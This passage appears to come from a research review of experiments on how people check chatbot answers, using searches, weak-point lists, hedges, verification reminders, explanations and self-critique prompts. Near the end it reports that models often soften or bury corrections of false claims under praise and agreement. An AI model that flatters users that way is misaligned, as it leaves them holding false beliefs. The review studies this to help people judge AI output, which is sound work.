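Nahar and colleagues' study suggests when looking things up is likely to work, though it didn't test lists of weak points. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, so most people only had to read it and compare it with the chatbot's. The search box also came with an editable query based on the original question. That kind of search can turn up the right answer even if the chatbot never mentioned it, whereas a search for one of the chatbot's claims may only confirm a detail.

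Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were wrong, which also favoured checking. Participants rated answers instead of deciding whether to accept them, so their scores can't be compared with a deference baseline. Nahar and colleagues also note earlier research in which searching led people towards popular falsehoods.

### Lists that direct attention

These answers were short, but in a long one people also have to decide which parts to check. Some rely on instinct. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), about half of the participants said they checked answers selectively, and one checked only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear. A non-expert who relies on instinct will miss many errors, because a false birthplace looks as plausible as a true one.

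A well-targeted list can help people check an answer. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 18 people check long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each person checked two answers and could investigate only five items in each, for instance by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model. For one answer, they saw every sentence labeled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, they used U-Lens, software that ranks specific details to check and explains what might be wrong with each.

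People used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on text that contained no error when they had the labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished in about 22 minutes with U-Lens instead of 29, and 13 of the 18 said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct.

Participants also had to judge whether the items they checked were wrong. They judged 72.5% correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly everything they checked with U-Lens did contain an error, so marking every item as wrong would have scored about 97%. Participants didn't know this, and some may have lost points by putting off a judgment. But the result suggests that people often failed to recognize an error even when they were looking directly at it and had sources available.

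A chatbot user can't get this kind of list just by asking. U-Lens uses the probabilities the model gave to its words, which most chatbots don't display, and Mei and colleagues calibrated it with judgments from GPT-5.4, which could search the web. They also avoided nearly flawless answers, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms the list would cause with a sound answer. Six participants worried that focusing on the listed items broke up their reading, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. If other users do the same, they will be less likely to notice errors that aren't on the list.

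Showing people a breakdown of the model's doubts can also lead them to check less. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw each answer split into a main claim and arguments for and against it, with the model's stated uncertainty about each. This is close to what a weak-point prompt produces. These participants searched the web and opened the supplied links less than people who saw no uncertainty information. They were also less confident in their own answers, but not reliably more accurate.

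They may have felt that the model had already done the checking. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and one similarly took high stated confidence to mean that the system had verified its answer. So far, few people seem to rely on the model this way. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 US users by the same researchers, looking things up online was among the most common ways to check an answer, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common.

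When checking an answer against a document, it is safer to ask where to look than to ask for an explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI-generated answers: the whole document, passages selected by a search program, and explanations written by a language model. It reports that the passages and the explanations both made checking faster, but the explanations led people to rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones.

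### Weak points that a non-expert can act on

A weak point is worth checking if the user can find out the truth about it and the result could change the answer. Assumptions about the user often meet both conditions. The best factual doubts to check are names, dates, figures and definitions that the user can look up in one place and understand without training.

In the Reno example, anyone can settle the question by looking up the two cities' longitudes. A suggestion to check that Los Angeles is on the coast would be just as easy to follow, but the user would confirm a true statement and probably become more confident in the wrong answer.

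Doubts about how a rule applies are much harder to check. A non-expert may find an exception in contract law but be unable to tell whether it covers their case, or read about a drug interaction but not know whether it matters at their dose. Listing such a doubt can still give the user a question to ask a lawyer or pharmacist, but they shouldn't expect to settle it with a search.

Schwartz suggests asking the model which of its uncertainties is most likely to change its recommendation. The experts' ratings of GPT-4's priorities modestly support this, since the high-priority questions were helpful about twice as often as the rest. The user could also decide, before looking anything up, what result would show that the answer is wrong. That might keep them from counting every confirmed detail in the answer's favour, although none of these experiments tested this.

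Even if every item on the list turns out to be fine, the answer may contain errors the model didn't list. A patient who checked everything GPT-4o suggested about its isotretinoin answer could still have missed the conflicting advice about when to stop taking the drug.

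## How well do people judge hedges, criticisms and contradictions?

Users who don't look anything up can rely only on the wording of the self-critique, which may include hedges such as "I'm not certain", objections to particular claims, or a statement that contradicts the first answer. Any of these can lead people to reject more wrong answers, but that alone doesn't mean they have judged well, because someone who has become suspicious of everything would do the same.

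A warning that only makes people more suspicious raises their rejection rates for right and wrong answers by similar amounts. If it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap between the two rates widens. Suppose someone rejects 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a gap of 20 points. If a warning moves those rates to 50% and 30%, they catch more errors, but the gap is the same. If it moves them to 50% and 10%, the gap doubles to 40 points.

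In nearly all the experiments on this question, researchers supplied the hedges, warnings and criticisms. Participants asked for them in only one small study.

### When people typed the follow-ups themselves

In the second part of the ChatGPT study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the 16 participants returned to the three questions they had each answered with ChatGPT-4o's help and used follow-up prompts. The researchers suggested some of these, including "Explain why your answer may be wrong", "Explain how confident you are in the answer" and "I think you are wrong. Try again". Few if any other experiments come this close to testing self-critique prompts on users.

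Participants gave the same final answer both times in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, they changed a wrong answer to a right one. At least ten of the original answers were wrong, so most of the errors remained. In two of the three corrections, ChatGPT gave the right answer the second time, and the participant only had to accept it.

Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, although the answers had hardly changed. Some said they were more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, repetition was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

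The study had 16 participants, half of whom had technical knowledge of language models. It had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without the prompts. Participants also chose their own follow-ups, and many asked for sources instead of criticism. The results therefore can't show whether asking for criticism had an effect of its own.

Checking sources may have helped more. Over both parts, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources. One question was about putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the amount on each square after that. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant initially accepted its answer, then found the mistake when checking the sources.

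### Hedges that carry no information

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on a much larger group in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer, and let them search the web. Of these participants, 290 also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong.

Half of the replies shown to one group began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and half of those shown to another group began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right. Hedges would be just as uninformative if a model, when asked to express doubt, expressed it equally about every answer.

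| Group | Final answer matched the system's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Replies without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the replies | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the replies | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis suggests that hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, since accuracy rose on questions the system got wrong and did not fall on those it got right.

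Comparing hedged and unhedged replies for the same people within each group gives a different impression.

| Replies | Rejected when right | Rejected when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 7.8% | 43.6% | 36 points |
| First-person group, hedge | 10.8% | 52.0% | 41 points |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 5.2% | 32.8% | 28 points |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 16.9% | 48.0% | 31 points |

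The immediate effect of a hedge was mostly to make people more likely to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Hedges widened the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and right answers by only a few points, and neither group judged hedged replies significantly more accurately than unhedged ones.

The first-person group seems to have done better partly because they were more careful throughout. They rejected 43.6% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33.0% among people who never saw a hedge. Perhaps seeing hedges in some answers made them warier of the rest. More of them reported reading the linked sources and searching the web, although these differences weren't significant.

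An uninformative hedge could still help people tell right answers from wrong ones by prompting them to check the answers themselves. The share of answers for which people reported doing their own search rose from 23% to 34% when a first-person hedge appeared. Users who respond to a hedge only by trusting the answer less would miss this benefit.

Even with hedges, people often relied on the system when it was wrong. They accepted 48% of the wrong answers that came with a first-person hedge. People without the system reached the same wrong answers only 35% of the time, and they finished sooner.

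Doubt was unusually helpful because the system's accuracy was low. Applied to the rates in the second table, the rule used for opposing cases implies that a first-person hedge would help if the system were right less than about 74% of the time, and an impersonal one if it were right less than about 57% of the time. These thresholds are rough because they rest on rough estimates, but many chatbots are right more often than that on the questions people ask them.

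Frequent hedging also made the first-person group less willing to use the system again, and one participant found it too non-committal to trust. Another assumed it was mostly right whenever it sounded confident. People used to hedges could come to treat a reply without one as reliable, which would be a mistake if the model hedges at random.

Kim and colleagues' participants saw hedges they hadn't asked for, and most took them to mean the system had struggled with the question. Someone who types "What are you unsure about?" knows they asked for the doubt, so they may discount it. That would make them less suspicious of the answer and less likely to check it.

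### Warnings, highlighted doubts and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three other aids in a study of 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for half of the LSAT advice to be wrong.

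One group saw the advice unaltered, and a second saw it with a fixed reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with words the model had given a low probability highlighted in red or pink, which is a little like a list of weak points. A fourth saw reasoning that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work the answer out.

The table covers LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

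| Form of advice | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34% | 44% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 29% | 56% | 27 points |
| Highlighted doubts | 48% | 62% | 14 points |
| Answer withheld | 42% | 63% | 21 points |

Highlighting mainly made people more suspicious. Their rejection rate rose by 18 points for wrong advice and by 14 points for correct advice. Withholding the answer had a better ratio of gains to losses, but the improvement could be due to chance.

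Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice (p = 0.04). This result is odd. The same sentence appeared under every piece of advice, so it could help only by making people think harder, yet people who saw it spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't. Bo and colleagues also made twelve such comparisons, counting three ways of scoring the bean estimates, and only this one passed the usual threshold. On average, about one in twenty comparisons will pass by chance when there is no real effect. The reminder needs a second test before anyone relies on it.

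Even if the effect is real, it may not extend to questions of fact. The researchers chose problems that an ordinary person could reason through, so a participant who paused could find the flaw in bad advice. Pausing gives a person no new information about a fact such as the longitude of Reno. The researchers also suspect that people would learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

None of the aids improved the balance between following helpful advice and resisting unhelpful advice on the bean estimates. When the advice left out the final figure, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell significantly, from 91% to 67%, and the share who resisted unhelpful advice rose significantly, from 15% to 43%. Many people may have been unwilling to finish the calculation, which would lower reliance regardless of the quality of the advice.

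For most participants, confidence was a poor guide to how well they had judged the advice. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Those who saw the reminder did somewhat better, in that when they adopted the advice, their confidence rose less if it was wrong. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study also became more confident in wrong answers as they did their research.

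Advice raised participants' scores on the LSAT questions from 36% to 46%. Accepting all of it would have given them about 50%, but they rejected some good advice and accepted some bad advice. Because each question had five options, rejecting a wrong answer often led only to a different wrong answer.

### Explanations, and the wish to ask more

A chatbot's objection is itself an explanation, usually a fluent and detailed one. The main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* measured how persuasive such explanations are. Its 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the reply included an explanation and whether it had three links to sources.

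The researchers generated the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend and asking why it was correct. An opposing-case prompt produces much the same kind of explanation.

| Contents of the reply | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Would follow up when right | Would follow up when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
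| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. The changes from row to row are therefore more informative than the agreement rates themselves.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, and more confident in it, whether it was right or wrong. If a plausible defence can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, a plausible criticism can probably make them more likely to reject a right one, although the experiment didn't test criticisms.

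The last two columns are relevant to when people would think of using a self-critique prompt. Participants could write a follow-up question for Theta, although they never saw a reply. When Theta gave a bare answer, they wanted to ask something about two-thirds of the time or more. When it added an explanation, that fell to 28%, and they were no more likely to ask when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Most chatbots explain their answers by default, so many users may see no reason to question wrong answers.

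Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In replies without an explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. When a reply had both sources and an explanation, people were also twice as likely to want to follow up on a wrong answer as on a right one.

But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the answer was wrong, people ended up right 37% of the time if they clicked, compared with 24% if they had links and ignored them, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even after opening a source, people agreed with the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time.

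The links were also unusually good. The researchers took them from the search service Perplexity and found that they were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Anyone who read them therefore had a fair chance of noticing when they contradicted the answer. A chatbot misled by a bad web page might instead cite that page.

Some participants judged answers by whether they had links, and 29 said in their comments that they had rejected answers for having no sources. The researchers had assigned the links at random, so this rule would have rejected right and wrong answers equally often. Another 45 gave a much better reason for disagreeing with Theta, which was that the linked pages contradicted it.

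### Contradictions

A contradiction within a reply is one of the few signs of error that readers can spot without knowing the subject. For example, Theta wrongly said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. A reader can see that 213 million is about half of 430 million, not two-thirds.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction of this kind. The contradictions helped, but people still agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

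When wrong answers had no explanation, people agreed with them about 73% of the time. Compared with that rate, a contradiction did little more than cancel the extra trust that an explanation had created. The comparison is also uncertain because the contradictions occurred naturally in the replies to three questions, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

None of the experiment's explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a reader who rejected every contradictory reply would never have rejected a right answer. The experiment shows less overreliance, but it can't show how often contradictions would lead readers to reject right answers. Self-critique prompts can lead a model to contradict right answers, as GPT-5.2 often did in Saadat and Nemzer's test. A user who treated contradiction as a sign of error would have been misled each time.

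A contradiction may be more useful as a reason to keep asking than as a sign that the later answer is right. In the smaller ChatGPT study, one participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT said the car debuted in 2008, and later said 2006. Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the two dates lead to opposite answers. The participant checked individual facts over three more rounds and got the right answer.

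### Flaws in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* tested whether people notice flawed reasoning when asked to look for it. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short moral scenario, a language model's reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that wasn't in the picture or the text.

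Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Because some of the reasoning was sound, this experiment can measure how well readers distinguish flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, and they did so fairly well. They were over four times as likely to report an error when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail as when it was sound. When a step was missing, they were only about 2.5 times as likely to report an error, and six in ten noticed nothing.

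These rates are probably higher than non-experts would achieve with chatbot answers. Participants could compare an invented detail with the picture in front of them, and most adults have some experience in judging behaviour. A chatbot user who doesn't know the subject can't spot an invented study or a false date this way. The findings on contradictions should apply better to chatbot users, since finding a contradiction takes only attention to the text.

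Missing steps are harder for both people and models to spot. In the same study, models that looked for the errors also caught contradictions and invented details much more reliably than omissions, which were the most common flaw in models' ordinary reasoning. A general request for criticism may therefore be least effective at finding omissions, where readers need the most help. Asking specifically what the answer leaves out could work better, but might produce more false alarms.

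Finding an error also affected people's view of the verdict less than one might expect. Contradictions raised error reports by more than 50 percentage points but lowered average agreement with the verdict by only 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. This can be reasonable, because a bad argument may have a true conclusion. It may also explain why so many people accepted Theta's contradictory answers, since some may have noticed the contradiction and still thought the answer was right.

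Trust correlated very strongly with agreement (0.82), and people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. The researchers conclude that people tend to trust a system whose verdict they share and don't look hard at its reasoning. The results could also mean that finding an error made people agree less, especially since the question about errors came first, or that both explanations are true.

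If agreement does reduce scrutiny, the effect matters most when the user has a mistaken hunch. Someone who already thinks Los Angeles must be farther west will agree with the chatbot's answer and may skim any criticism of it. They may then be more critical of a sound objection than of the bad argument it challenges.

Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" also cut the odds that a reader would report an error by roughly 40% compared with neutral wording, but changed agreement and trust little. The estimate appears to combine sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. Readers would then have been less suspicious, but not necessarily worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. The finding suggests that readers may be slow to question an objection that a model states confidently in a self-critique.

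### Criticism that readers miss

A sound objection can also fail because the reader doesn't notice it or doesn't take it as a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to requests that contained a false statement. In one type of request, a student asked for search terms to study a supposed fact, and in another, a professor asked for related papers.

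Pushback appeared in 65.3% of the models' replies to these requests. Usually, fewer than half of those replies disagreed plainly, with a phrase such as "is false". The others used softer wording, such as "an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all replies, and 60.1% of Gemini's, the models mixed pushback with praise or agreement, which generally came first. The replies averaged 47 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback.

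The researchers recruited 300 people, 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. Each person read five replies of one kind: a direct refutation, indirect pushback, agreement followed by indirect pushback, or agreement alone. They rated how accurate the student's statement was on a five-point scale before and after reading.

Among English and German speakers, only direct refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after direct refutation, fewer than half of the final ratings marked the false statement as inaccurate (46.7% in English and 43.8% in German). After indirect pushback, about 29% did in both languages.

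Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that agreed first and then pushed back indirectly reliably lowered ratings. This difference is hard to interpret because each language had its own statements and replies, and only about 25 people per language read each kind of reply.

Every statement in the reader study was false, so a fall in the ratings could equally reflect general suspicion or an ability to tell false statements from true ones. The experiment can't show whether direct refutations of true statements would have been just as persuasive. If so, plainer criticism would help users when the critic is accurate but harm them when it isn't.

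The criticism also concerned a student's claim, not an answer the model had given. Readers had been told to pick out the three best search terms, so they weren't looking for criticism. A person who has just asked a chatbot how its answer might be wrong will read the reply with that question in mind and should miss less. They may still struggle to tell whether "this is increasingly debated" means that the answer is wrong or only that it has critics.

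The models were much more direct when the researchers simply asked whether the statement was true. After a long critique, a user can likewise ask for a yes or no on whether the original answer is still correct. This would make the model's position easier to see, but the user would still have to decide whether to believe it.
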